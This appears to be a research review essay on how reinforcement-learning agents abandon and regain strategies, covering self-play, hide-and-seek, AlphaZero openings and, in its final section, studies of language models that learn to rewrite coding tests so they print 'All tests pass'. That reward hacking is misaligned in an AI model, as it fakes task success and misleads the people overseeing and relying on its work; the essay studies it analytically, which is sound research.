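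Normalisation also removes the size of the gap. At w = 1.4, defence is better by only 0.1 points, but a lone defence among 16 games still gets +3.9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. In this idealised game, the penalty determines only which strategy gains, so a weight just past the flip point has the same effect as one far past it. In real games, scores vary within each strategy, and that noise would hide a tiny gap. Even so, a small change of weight can have a larger effect under group normalisation than the change in average return suggests.

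Chance also matters when both strategies are common. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) analyses natural-gradient learning when the gradient must be estimated from noisy rewards. The probabilities follow the replicator equation with random fluctuations and a correction that grows with the square of the learning rate. Two runs with the same weights can therefore switch strategies at different times.

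Sampling also removes part of the natural gradient's advantage. To make a rare action's logit move as fast as a common one's, the algorithm must divide each sampled update by the action's probability. An action with a probability of 0.0001 then produces no update for thousands of rollouts, followed by one multiplied by 10,000. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that this division cancels out in the plain softmax update but not in the update proposed by Hennes and colleagues, which therefore has higher variance when sampled.

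### Shared parameters

So far each strategy has had a logit of its own. With the shared parameters of a neural network, learning one strategy can undo another. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, solved the smallest case exactly. Translated into the flag game, it has two kinds of map. Attack is the right choice on open maps and defence on maps with narrow corridors, and a right choice earns 1 point. The policy has one parameter for each kind of map and a third that makes attack more likely on both. If x is the probability of attacking on open maps and y the probability of defending on narrow ones, then

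dy/dt = 2y²(1 − y)² − x(1 − x) y(1 − y),

and the equation for x is the same with the letters exchanged. The first term is the plain gradient from above with D = 1. The second is the interference that comes through the shared parameter.

Suppose the agent attacks half the time on open maps (x = 0.5) and defends only 10 percent of the time on narrow ones (y = 0.1). The first term for y is then 0.016 and the second is 0.023, so defence becomes rarer on narrow maps even though it earns a reward there. x climbs quickly, and once it passes about 0.8, there is little left to learn on open maps and the interference fades. By then y has dipped to about 8 percent, and it recovers from there, although the reward has stayed constant throughout.

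Schaul and his co-authors call a region winner-take-all if learning one component makes all the others stall or get worse. In their two-situation example, a policy that starts out poor in both has a better than even chance of starting in such a region. When eight situations competed for the same parameters, the agents learned them mostly one at a time, and each plateau lasted far longer than the one before. Interference lowered performance in the last situations throughout, so the agent was very unlikely to choose the right action in them when it began to learn them.

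Two changes removed the effect in these experiments: giving each situation its own network, and collecting experience with random actions. Random actions break the link between how often the policy chooses an action and how much it learns about that action. With even 10 percent random actions, learning no longer stops completely at p = 0. The problem is specific to a policy learning from its own behaviour. When the researchers trained the same policy on the correct answers instead, the interference was just as strong but the plateaus disappeared.

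Sharing can also help. In the driving example from *A Snapshot of Influence*, the agent learned to slow down behind one car partly from experience in other, similar situations. An abandoned strategy may benefit in the same way. An agent that only attacks still practises finding its way around the map and spotting opponents, so it has less to relearn when defence is rewarded again. We know little about how task similarity affects the balance of help and harm. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the relation between forgetting and task similarity as not yet quantified.

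### Entropy bonuses and penalties for leaving the starting model

Many training recipes contain a term that stops rare strategies from dying out. An entropy bonus adds to the objective a number τ times the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. With two strategies, the policy then settles where the worse one has probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(gap ÷ τ)).

If attack is better by 1 point and τ is 0.2, defence settles at 0.7 percent. With τ = 0.1 it settles at 0.005 percent, so halving the bonus makes defence about 150 times rarer. When the penalty goes back up and defence becomes the better strategy, the bonus also helps defence become more common. At the start of the recovery, the bonus adds a push towards defence as large as attack's earlier advantage.

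*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves more generally that, with exact gradients and an entropy bonus, the probability of every action stays above some positive floor throughout training. The guarantee is weaker when gradients are estimated from samples. *Beyond Exact Gradients* (2021) shows that a floor then holds with high probability if the policy starts close to the best one and the batches are large enough.

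In language-model training, a common term of this kind is a penalty, subtracted from the reward, of β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. At the optimum, the odds of the worse strategy equal its odds under the starting model multiplied by e^(−gap ÷ β). If β is 0.5, the gap is 1 and the starting model defended in 20 percent of games, defence would settle at about 3 percent. If the starting model had defended in one game in 10,000, defence would settle at about one in 74,000. Unlike an entropy bonus, which protects every strategy equally, a KL penalty mainly protects strategies that the starting model already used.

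This protection covers only the situations in which training computes the penalty. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) trained vision-language models on a series of reasoning tasks and found that they still forgot earlier tasks under standard reinforcement learning. It attributes this to common methods computing the KL penalty on data from the current task, when forgetting comes from changes in behaviour on earlier ones. Its proposed method estimates these changes without replaying the earlier tasks, and it reduced forgetting in models of three sizes. In the flag game, a penalty that training computes only on open maps does not directly preserve defence on narrow ones.

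### Experiments with changed weights

In the card game Coup, players claim to hold cards that entitle them to certain moves, and may lie. An opponent can challenge the claim, and whoever is wrong loses a card. In *Strategy Masking*, Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025) used the game to vary a reward weight directly. Their agent learned separate estimates of the future reward each move would bring from winning, successful lies, successful challenges and baiting opponents into false challenges. It then chose the move with the highest weighted sum of the four. During training, only winning had a weight above zero.

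After training, the researchers varied the weight on lying from −5 to 5 and had the agent play 5,000 games at each setting, with no further learning. At a weight of 1, up to 70 percent of its actions were lies, and higher weights increased the share. At negative weights it hardly lied, and its win rate barely changed. At positive weights it won less often, probably because it began to lie when lying was risky.

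This confirms that a reward weight can switch a behaviour on and off. But no learning took place after the change, so the result doesn't show how long a policy takes to return to a strategy that training has suppressed. The agent could switch at once because it had kept a separate estimate for lying all along and had never used up any residual probability of lying. A policy-gradient agent keeps no such estimate, and Keane and colleagues say it is unclear how to extend their method to policies of that kind.

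Agents that have to relearn are more relevant to this question. In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018) built a game called Minecart, in which a cart collects two kinds of ore, sells them at its base and burns fuel. The weights are the price of each ore and the cost of fuel. The possible weights fall into seven regions, each with a different best policy. These policies include preferring one ore, driving more gently and, if fuel is expensive enough, collecting nothing. Minecart is like the flag game, but with seven strategies and boundaries between regions instead of a single flip point.

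In one set of runs, the researchers drew new weights at random every 50,000 steps. An ordinary agent, which learned only from the current weights, lost performance at each change and had to relearn policies it had known before. This was partly because the agent learned from a store of recent games, and after a long spell of expensive fuel the store contained little about digging for ore.

The researchers compared this agent with a network that receives the weights as an input, which they trained on the current weights and on randomly chosen earlier ones together. They also added a second store that keeps games with a wide variety of outcomes. The scores below are the average shortfall per game against the best possible policy over the whole run, so lower is better:

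| Agent | Recent games only | With varied old games |
|---|---|---|
| Learns only for current weights, doesn't see them | 0.324 | 0.285 |
| Sees the weights, practises only current ones | 0.347 | 0.210 |
| Sees the weights, also practises earlier ones | 0.253 | 0.180 |

The agent that saw the weights but practised only the current ones did slightly worse than the ordinary agent until it also had varied old games to learn from. These agents learn values rather than probabilities, so the equations for p don't apply to them. But stored games serve a similar purpose to residual probability, because they supply examples of a strategy the agent no longer uses.

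When the weights drifted continuously, reaching a new target every ten games, the ordinary agent instead settled on one policy and used it for all weights. A strategy is thus most likely to disappear and return if the weights stay on each side of a flip point long enough for the policy to adapt. If they cross back and forth quickly, the policy adapts to something like the average. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, a conceptual forum post from 2026, predicts a similar difference between slow and fast changes. In a comment under the post, a reader reports an experiment on small transformers in which slower changes of task made repeated overwriting more likely.

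Later work mostly tries to avoid relearning by training one policy for the whole range of weights. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) does this with a policy-gradient method and notes that the best policies for similar weights often have much in common, so learning them separately wastes effort. A single policy may still not cover the whole range, however. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a popular technique in which the agent relabels each attempt with the trade-off it actually achieved. A simulated hopping robot that falls over after a few dozen steps achieves much the same trade-off whichever one was requested, so the relabelled data cover little of the range.

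With such a policy, changing the weights changes the behaviour immediately, which can cause unstable switching. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a four-legged robot with a second network that adjusts the weights on its goals as it walks. To prevent unstable switching, this network changes the weights less often than the robot acts and is penalised for abrupt changes. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), a review, notes that instead of a weighted sum of goals, a designer may want a threshold, such as at most one conceded capture per game, which no set of weights can express. It cites a method that handles such changing preferences by letting related ones share parts of a network.

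### Where the two-strategy model fails

With only two strategies and a fixed gap, p can move in only one direction, but a third strategy is enough to change that. Suppose the flag game also includes wandering about, which yields no pick-ups and 2 conceded captures, and the penalty is fixed at 1. Attack then earns 1 point, defence 0.5 and wandering −2. Suppose also that an untrained agent wanders in 90 percent of games, defends in 9 percent and attacks in 1 percent. Attack and defence both score far above the average of about −1.7, but defence is nine times as common as attack, and under the plain gradient its logit rises more than seven times as fast. The agent therefore learns to defend first. Attack overtakes defence only after wandering has largely disappeared and training has had time to act on the half-point difference between the two.

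Geodesic, a group that studies how language models develop during training, simulated a version of this with cheating. The simulated model can solve 80 percent of its tasks honestly, while cheating always works. If cheating starts out rare enough, the model learns the honest solution first and switches to cheating after much more training. When Geodesic sampled small groups of rollouts instead of using exact gradients, some runs found the cheat early by luck, so runs from the same starting point could end up with different strategies. The group stresses that results from toy models don't prove that large language models behave the same way.

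In the two-strategy game, neither strategy gains on the other at w = 4/3, where both earn the same. But Barzdukas and colleagues prove that if there is at least one worse alternative, the more common of two equally good strategies keeps gaining on the other. An early accident can therefore decide which one dominates, and restoring the original weights won't undo it.

A useless third action can also slow a strategy's return. When Hennes and colleagues added to matching pennies an action that always forfeits the round, the regret of plain softmax gradient grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while Hedge's stayed constant. After the opponent switches to tails, heads earns −1, the same as forfeiting, so a player that still shows heads in almost every round averages close to −1. Heads is therefore barely worse than the player's average, and its logit falls very slowly. Tails is played too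 rarely for its logit to rise quickly.

Some changes in behaviour may have little to do with any gap in reward. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that, in typical value-based agents playing Atari games, a handful of updates changes the preferred action in a large fraction of situations. The two-strategy model can't represent this because its curves are smooth. A dip in a behaviour's rate at one checkpoint may be a fluctuation of this kind that disappears a few updates later.

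## Do strategies come and go when the reward stays fixed?

In the flag game, stronger opponents shifted the balance towards defence, just as a larger penalty did. A strategy can therefore come and go while every reward weight stays the same, so a change in behaviour doesn't prove that the reward changed. The opponents may have improved, the agent may have become skilled enough to benefit from a different strategy, or it may have found a new strategy by chance. Published experiments contain likely examples of all three, but few of them tested the cause.

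### Cycles in self-play

In rock-paper-scissors, self-play can change the policy forever. A win earns 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Let r, p and s be the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, and suppose the policy trains against an exact copy of itself. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so it earns s − p on average. The policy as a whole earns zero, because whatever one copy wins the other loses. The replicator equation then becomes

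dr/dt = r(s − p)

dp/dt = p(r − s)

ds/dt = s(p − r).

A policy that mostly plays rock makes paper profitable. Once paper is common, scissors becomes profitable, and after that rock again. If the policy starts with 80 percent rock, it goes through this cycle:

| Time | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 5 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0 |
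| 15 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0 |

Each move drops to about 3 percent between its peaks. With thresholds of 30 and 10 percent, all three moves keep declining and reviving throughout training, while the reward stays at zero.

The three growth rates add up to zero, so the product r × p × s stays constant and the swings stay the same size. Hedge, the step-by-step version of the equation, makes the product slightly smaller with every update. The swings then widen until a move becomes so rare that it may no longer appear in the sampled games.

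Training against old copies removes the cause of the cycle. Over a full cycle log r returns to its starting value, so s − p must average zero, as must the other two differences. A pool of copies saved throughout the cycle therefore plays each move a third of the time on average. Against an opponent drawn at random from this pool, every move earns zero on average, so training favours none of them.

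Most games are less symmetrical than this. A skilled chess player beats a beginner with almost any opening, so old strategies need not return as opponents improve. Improving opponents can also lead to a series of new strategies, each countering the one before.

### Hide-and-seek

The best-known sequence of this kind comes from OpenAI. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained one to three hiders against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, boxes and two ramps. Agents could move objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. For the first 40 percent of each game of 240 time steps, the seekers could not move and neither team earned any reward. After that, the hiders got 1 point per step if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers got the opposite.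 The only other part of the reward was a penalty for leaving the play area, so agents earned nothing for touching a box or a ramp. The reward stayed the same throughout training.

Six phases followed one another:

| Phase | Games played before it appeared | What the other team did next |
|---|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | almost none | Hiders started to build |
| Hiders build a fort from boxes and lock it | about 25 million | Seekers climbed in |
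| Seekers push a ramp against the fort and climb over | about 100 million | Hiders removed the ramps |
| Hiders drag the ramps to the edge and lock them | about 110 million | Seekers found another way in |
| Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the fort | about 380 million | Hiders locked the boxes |
| Hiders lock every spare box before building | after 380 million | Nothing new |

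In their tests of training scale, Baker and colleagues report that the standard agents needed about 132 million games, or about 34 hours of training, to reach the fourth phase. The researchers were surprised that agents learned to ride on boxes. This worked because the simulator let an agent push itself along while standing on a box and holding it, so the box moved too.

Pushing a ramp against the fort must have become rarer after it emerged as a strategy. Once the hiders lock the ramps, seekers can't do it, even if their policy would still push a loose ramp. Box surfing then brought the ramps back into use. The behaviour probably declined and revived if it is defined as getting into the fort with the help of a ramp, but it only declined if it is defined as pushing a ramp against the fort.

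A fall and a return are clearer in a variant of the game. Baker and colleagues placed five food pellets in the middle of the area, each worth 1 point per step to the hiders, but only while no seeker could see any of them. Although this reward stayed the same throughout, the amount of food eaten fell at first as the seekers got better at chasing. It rose when the hiders learned to build forts around the food, levelled off when the seekers began to use ramps, and rose again when the hiders learned to defend against ramps.

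The researchers attribute these changes to the opposing team. The rules largely guarantee that they are right, since a hider can't eat while a seeker can see it. The rate of eating therefore measures how often hiders had the chance to eat, and reveals little about how strongly their policy favoured food.

Baker and colleagues argue that in the main game, each new strategy put pressure on the other team to adapt, and the order of events fits this well. They didn't test this by freezing one team or bringing back old opponents, but they did vary much of the rest of the training setup. Only four phases appeared without walls, and only two when the number and starting positions of players and objects were also fixed. When the network that estimated future reward saw only what the agents could see, the agents never got past ramp use in the available time. Training with small batches never converged.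 The same reward can therefore produce two strategies or six, depending on the other settings.

The agents also became worse at counting objects that had moved out of sight, though no opponent had made this skill useless. The researchers froze a policy from each phase and had it watch six boxes move behind walls to the left or right. They then trained a small classifier to predict, from the policy's internal state, how many boxes had gone each way. The classifier was far more accurate with the policy from the first phase than with those from all later phases. In a different test, in which an agent had to lock a box and find its way back, the policy from the last phase did 20 percent better than the one from the first. One network played both hiders and seekers, so learning to build may have overwritten what it used for counting. Agents with separate networks also went through all six phases,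 though they needed more games.

### Growing competence

An agent can also change strategy because it has become better at one of them. In the flag game, keep the penalty at 1 and the opponents fixed, and let only the agent's skills change:

| Stage | Attack: pick-ups, concessions, return | Defence: pick-ups, concessions, return | Better strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2, 2, **0** | 1, 0.5, **0.5** | defence |
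| Middle | 3, 2, **1** | 1, 0.5, **0.5** | attack |
| Late | 3, 2, **1** | 2, 0.25, **1.75** | defence |

At first the agent gets lost on its way to the enemy base, so attacking isn't worthwhile. Once it can find its way, it switches to attack. Later it learns to stop raiders quickly and make short trips of its own, and it goes back to defence. For this last switch, it has to get better at defending while it hardly ever defends, which is possible only if attack and defence share skills.

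AlphaGo Zero found and then discarded some of the standard corner sequences in Go, and DeepMind later measured similar changes in how its successor, AlphaZero, played chess. AlphaZero learns chess by self-play, knowing only the rules. Its network gives each legal move a probability, a search looks ahead from the promising moves, and training adjusts the network to the resulting games. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero discovered each of the 12 most popular human openings on its own and played them frequently in training. It also convincingly beat Stockfish, then a leading chess program, in games started from each of these openings. So AlphaZero might still be able to play an opening that had become rare in self-play.

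McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, examined checkpoints from full million-step training runs. For the first 25,000 steps, the network gave all opening moves almost equal probability. Standard openings then appeared within about 35,000 steps. After both sides advanced the king's pawn two squares (1. e4 e5), the network quickly learned two replies for White, advancing the queen's pawn (2. d4) and bringing out a knight (2. Nf3). It dropped the pawn move almost as quickly as it had adopted it, and the knight move became standard.

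The researchers attribute the burst of openings to what the network had learned just before. Between steps 10,000 and 30,000 it learned roughly how much each piece is worth, and sensible openings brought a tangible advantage only after that. They give no specific reason for the loss of 2. d4, but chess players know a likely one. Black takes the pawn, White's queen takes back, and Black attacks the queen while bringing out a knight. White has lost no material but has to use a move to save the queen. A player who only counts pieces has no reason to avoid this, but one who also values quick development does.

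Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, reviewed random samples of games between checkpoints before he saw the other results. He judged that the program valued pieces crudely at 16,000 training steps and soundly at 32,000, and that by 64,000 it was better at keeping its king safe. Matches between checkpoints also showed improvement. From sharp, tactical openings, the 64,000-step version won 82 percent of its games against the 32,000-step version and lost 4 percent.

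These changes can't be attributed to skill alone, because in self-play the opponent improves at the same rate. The move 2. d4 may have stopped working because White understood it better or because Black learned to punish it. McGrath and colleagues also point out that timing depends on the training setup. Every 1,000 steps, the program replaced the networks that played the training games. They expect that a different interval would change when standard openings appear, but they did not test this.

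McGrath and colleagues' comparison between runs is more informative. They trained AlphaZero four times, changing only the random seed, and the runs came to prefer different replies to the Ruy Lopez, where Black's main third moves are the Berlin Defence (3... Nf6) and 3... a6. After a million steps, two runs gave the Berlin Defence probabilities of 93 and 89 percent, and the other two gave 3... a6 probabilities of 89 and 86 percent. In theory the two moves are about equally good. Someone who saw only one run of each kind might look for a difference in reward, but the reward was the same in all four.

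The 2026 proof by Barzdukas and colleagues about equally good strategies suggests that early luck determined the choice. But the proof covers policy gradient methods, while AlphaZero learns from the results of its own search, so the proof applies here only by analogy.

Football agents first chase the ball and later learn to coordinate. In both experiments with populations of players, including the one with simulated humanoids, the reward weights evolved too. Better skills, better opponents and changing weights could each have contributed to the teamwork, much as in Capture the Flag.

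### Agents without opponents

Single-agent tasks have no opponents that could change. In *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2023) simulated a classic experiment in which a mouse has to find a platform hidden under cloudy water. Their agent searches a square arena for an invisible platform, which is always near the same corner. It earns 1 point for reaching the platform and nothing otherwise, and each attempt ends after 200 steps. In the version they studied most, the only landmark is a small poster on the north wall.

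The researchers trained ten agents and tested each at eight checkpoints, from the untrained policy to about 2.5 million steps. Each checkpoint made 100 attempts from the same starting positions, and an image classifier that was about 80 percent accurate sorted the paths into types. Untrained agents mostly got stuck near their starting point. They soon learned to circle the arena at a fixed distance from the walls, which eventually leads to the platform. Later, many headed straight for the platform or tried the nearest corner first and then corrected their course. Guessing a corner can be worthwhile when it requires no turn, because turning takes time in this task.

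Liu and Borisyuk suggest that some agents succeed early by circling and then come to rely on it. They tried several changes to training to see whether they could prevent this. In one set of runs, the agents also had to predict simple facts, such as which wall they were facing or which quarter of the arena they were in. These predictions earned no reward but trained the same network. These agents hardly circled late in training, and many never developed the habit. More of them were stuck early on, but they ended up with better routes. Combining much larger batches with a bigger network had a similar effect.

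These experiments show that an intermediate strategy can appear in one run and be nearly absent in another with the same reward. They don't cleanly separate exploration from skill, since an agent with information about which way it is facing can both find a direct route and follow it more reliably. Adding a small bonus for visiting new parts of the arena changes the reward. The bonus almost eliminated getting stuck and sped up early learning, but it did not clearly improve the final policies.

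In one version of the maze, an early behaviour came back. Two pairs of wall colours made opposite corners look the same, so the best strategy was to try one corner and then the other. Most agents learned this, but late in training some became completely stuck again. Standing still never earned any reward, so a change in reward is unlikely to explain its return. A more likely cause is a feedback loop that Liu and Borisyuk describe for small batches. A policy that gets slightly worse reaches the platform less often, so it collects fewer useful examples and gets worse still. Repeating the runs with larger batches would test this explanation.

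### The foragers again

The foraging agents stayed close to their starting point until about 20,000 iterations into training and then began to roam, although their reward formula never changed. Simmons-Edler and colleagues regard the switch as part of a staged build-up of skills. Vision and memory also seem to matter, since agents that could see only what was in front of them explored farther early in training, and agents without memory got trapped in small loops and died sooner.

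The timing of the switch is not very precise because the researchers recorded data only once every 2,048 iterations. Pruning is also a possible complication. The researchers' standard settings remove weak connections from the network at step 20,000, until only about 10 percent are left. If "step" means iteration here, the network lost most of its connections at about the time its behaviour changed.

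Simmons-Edler and colleagues found that pruned and unpruned agents earned similar rewards. This is weak evidence about whether pruning caused the switch, since the reward curves only partly showed the switch. It would be better to compare how far unpruned agents travel before and after iteration 20,000, or to move the pruning to iteration 30,000 and see whether the switch moves with it.

### Learning from copies of oneself

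Ha and Jeong (2023), in *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a policy that adopted and abandoned simpler rules one after another. In their simulation, 100 individuals look for good solutions to a puzzle. A solution is a string of 15 ones and zeros, and changing a single digit can alter its payoff considerably. At each of 200 steps, an individual sees the solutions and payoffs of three others chosen at random and produces a new solution. All 100 use the same policy, but each earns only its own payoff. The puzzle changes in every training round, so the policy can't memorise an answer and has to learn how to search.

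| Training rounds | Rule the policy mostly follows |
|---|---|
| Start | Search at random |
| From about 1,500 | Copy the most common solution |
| From about 2,500 | Copy the solution with the highest payoff |
| After 3,000 | Copy the best solution if it beats one's own, otherwise search at random |

The average payoff rose throughout, while the randomness of the policy's output fell and then rose again. Random search thus came back, but only in one kind of situation. Its rate across all situations would partly recover, although the final rule is far better than the initial one. The final rule also beat the 12 hand-written rules the researchers compared it with, averaging a payoff of 83 against 78 for the best of them.

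Ha and Jeong attribute the return to the fact that when everyone copies, no new solutions enter the group and nobody can improve. An individual that searches at random is very unlikely to find something better, but if it does, the others can copy the discovery and build on it.

The researchers intervened only on an earlier part of the sequence. When they stopped telling the policy how common each solution was, it took longer to learn. They think this supports their guess that copying the majority helps the policy learn to copy the best. When they removed the ranking of payoffs, the policy needed far more training to reach its final rule. Neither result explains why random search returned.

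Strictly speaking, this is also a multi-agent task, because the other 99 individuals change whenever the policy does. A new solution is worth more in a group of copiers than in a group that already searches, so the return of random search may resemble the cycle in rock-paper-scissors more than the progress of a lone agent in a maze. One could test this by training one learner among individuals that always copy the best solution and another among individuals that follow the final rule, then comparing how much each learner searches.

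### How to tell the causes apart

Continuing training from a saved checkpoint with the reward weights or the opponents frozen, as proposed for Capture the Flag, would help here too. To tell skill from chance discovery, researchers would need one more run from the same checkpoint. They would add a few examples of the new strategy to the training data and see whether the policy keeps using it or soon drops it.

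| Cause of the switch | Does it happen with frozen weights? | Does it happen with frozen opponents? | Does the policy keep the new strategy after a few examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward weights changed | no | yes | no |
| Opponents improved | yes | no | no |
| The agent became more skilled | yes | yes | no |
| The agent found a strategy by chance | yes | yes | yes |

The last column assumes that researchers add the examples early, before the weights, opponents or skills have changed much. Training then gives the policy no incentive to keep a strategy that doesn't yet raise the reward. If the strategy would have raised the reward from the start and the agent had never tried it, a few examples should be enough for it to spread.

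Agents may need strong opponents in order to improve, so if they don't switch strategies against frozen opponents, they may lack the skill to do so. Replaying old opponents avoids this problem. In hide-and-seek, one could further train seekers that have learned box surfing against hiders from the second phase, which leave the ramps loose. If the seekers go back to pushing ramps, the opponents' behaviour had probably kept them from it. The time this takes would also give an idea of how likely the seekers still were to try the old strategy.

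Another method uses less compute because it needs no further training. At each checkpoint, researchers can force the policy to use the old strategy in some games and the new one in others, always against the same opponent, and compare the results. For AlphaZero, this would mean playing 2. d4 and 2. Nf3 at every checkpoint against one fixed version of the program. If 2. d4 scored as well as 2. Nf3 until White's play improved, growing skill would be the better explanation. If 2. d4 kept scoring well against the fixed opponent after the network had stopped choosing it, the more likely explanation would be that Black's replies had improved in self-play.

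This takes a fair number of games. With 1,000 games for each move and scores near 50 percent, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of up to 2.2 percentage points, so a gap below about 4 points could easily be chance. Playing that many is manageable, since McGrath and colleagues played 1,000 games for each comparison between checkpoints, at roughly one second per move.

Repeated runs can also help show whether a strategy depends on a lucky discovery or on steadily growing skill. A strategy that depends on luck should appear at very different times in different runs, or not at all in some, while one that depends on growing skill should appear at about the same time in each. AlphaZero's understanding of chess concepts developed in much the same way in a second run, but its reply to the Ruy Lopez differed between runs.

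## How does cheating on coding tests fade and return in language models?

A language model that writes code can earn reward by solving the problem or by tampering with the tests. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models on such tasks. Tampering was common at first, faded, and then returned in a form that worked, although the scoring rule never changed. Their experiments suggest that it returned because the models solved too few problems without tampering. It is less clear how the models found a method that worked.

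### Write access to the tests

The two models were Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-instruct, with about 4 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with about 3 billion. Both date from late 2024, before developers routinely trained models by reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. Wu and Tang chose them for this reason, so that any cheating would come from the new training rather than an earlier round.

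The tasks were medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles. The model received a description of the problem and the opening line of the function it had to write. Its code earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 only if it passed every test.

The tests were in a function called run_tests(), which the model could not change in the ordinary version of the experiment. In the other version, the model could rewrite the function as part of its answer, which imitates a permissions mistake. The prompt never mentioned that this was possible. Training used the GRPO algorithm. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 16 problems, 256 in all, and the standard run lasted 200 steps.

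### Three phases

| Steps | Most common behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 10 | Many answers rewrite the tests but keep real checks | Most of these rewrites fail |
| About 10 to 25 | Most answers leave the tests alone | Few solve the problem |
| From about 25 | Answers replace the tests with a printed message | Almost any code passes |

At step 5, for example, Phi wrote a function to tell whether two strings are one edit apart, and added three checks of its own. In one check, it wrongly treated "abc" and "abdc" as not one edit apart, although inserting a single letter turns the first into the second. Wu and Tang mark this check as the one that failed, and the answer scored 0.5. At step 100, Phi's version of run_tests() just printed "All tests pass", and the answer scored the full 3.5.

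The first phase may not have been cheating. Programmers often put a few tests below their code, and a model that has learned from such code may do the same out of habit. Wu and Tang call these answers failed hacks because they overwrite the official tests, but a rewrite that still contains real checks is a poor way to cheat. On this reading, a harmless habit faded because it reduced the model's reward, and cheating began only at around step 25.

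The definition of the behaviour therefore matters, as it did for the StarCraft agents that exploited regrowing shields. Rewriting the tests in general was common, then declined and returned, while rewriting them so that any solution passes emerged but did not decline and return.

Both models went through the same three phases in each of five runs with different random seeds, so the pattern is better supported than the return of defence in Capture the Flag. The timing is less certain because Wu and Tang give approximate steps and set no thresholds. The learning rate also climbed to its full value over the first 10 steps, which may partly explain why the first phase lasted about that long. The retreat was so short that someone who saved a checkpoint every 50 steps would have missed it.

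### Why scarce honest reward favours cheating

The way GRPO calculates advantages makes it plausible that cheating would both fade and return. In a hypothetical group of 16 answers that all compile, eight rewrite the tests and fail. The other eight leave the tests alone, and one of them solves the problem. Like the lone game of defence in the flag game, the successful answer gets an advantage of +3.9, and the others get about −0.26 each. The advantages total +2.1 for the eight answers that leave the tests alone and −2.1 for the eight that rewrite them, so rewriting becomes rarer.

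Now suppose that one answer in a later group contains a rewrite that always passes. Its advantage depends on how many of the other 15 answers solve the problem honestly:

| Honest answers that pass, out of 15 | Advantage of the one cheat |
|---|---|
| 0 | +3.9 |
| 3 | +1.7 |
| 8 | +0.9 |
| 12 | +0.5 |
| 15 | 0 |

The cheat earns 3.5 points in every row, but training reinforces it strongly when the model rarely solves the problem, because few other answers score well. When the model often solves the problem, training also reinforces the honest answers.

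Wu and Tang tested this idea in two ways. First, they replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi kept solving problems honestly and never moved on to successful cheating, but Llama, which solved fewer of the problems, still did.

By itself, this result could also mean that harder problems provoke cheating directly. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on Wordle and two puzzles that offered ways to cheat, and most of the models cheated more as the games got harder. The models were not learning during the games, so a lack of reward in training can't explain the increase.

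The second test avoids this problem. Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, to 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10 out of the 256. They compared these runs with one on the easy and medium problems without a limit, so difficulty could not explain the differences. Each answer still received the same score as before. In both models, lowering the limit shortened the retreat and made successful cheating begin sooner.

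The limit on honest answers differs somewhat from natural scarcity. A model that reaches the limit has found more correct answers than training uses, whereas a model facing hard problems has not found them. Because the limit applies only to honest answers, it in effect lowers the weight on honest success and leaves the weight on cheating unchanged. It is good evidence that honest answers and cheats compete for the policy's probability. When training moved from easy to difficult problems, cheating started earlier than under many alternatives. *SimHack* (2026) offers a similar explanation for this, which is that correct answers become rarer late in training, just when they would have to compete with cheats.

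Scarcity probably affects when cheating appears more than whether it earns more points than honest solving. A model that solves 80 percent of its problems earns 2.9 points on average, while a cheat that always works earns 3.5. Geodesic's simulated model had the same honest success rate and eventually switched to cheating. Phi might do the same on the easier problems in a run much longer than 200 steps.

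### Did honest practice teach the models to cheat?

Wu and Tang suggest that trying to solve the problems honestly during the retreat gave the models a better idea of what passes, which helped them cheat more effectively later. This is their interpretation of the change in method, and they did not test it.

One simpler explanation is luck. The retreat lasted about 15 steps, or 3,840 answers. If one answer in 1,000 contained a rewrite that always passes, the chance of at least one appearing in that time would be 98 percent. Training could strongly reinforce even one such answer. The earlier habit of rewriting tests also left the models with some probability of writing this function, so they did not have to discover it from scratch.

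Another possibility is that training gradually removed the checks. Phi's answer at step 5 already printed "All tests passed." after its three checks, and removing them would have left nearly the same cheat as at step 100. Rewrites with fewer checks fail less often, so training may have favoured them even as rewriting became rarer overall. Counting the checks per rewrite over the first 25 steps would show whether this happened.

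The experiment with the limit on correct answers also counts somewhat against the suggestion. With lower limits, honest practice shaped the model less, yet successful cheating began sooner. If the models needed that practice, one might expect cheating to begin later, though a few steps may have been enough.

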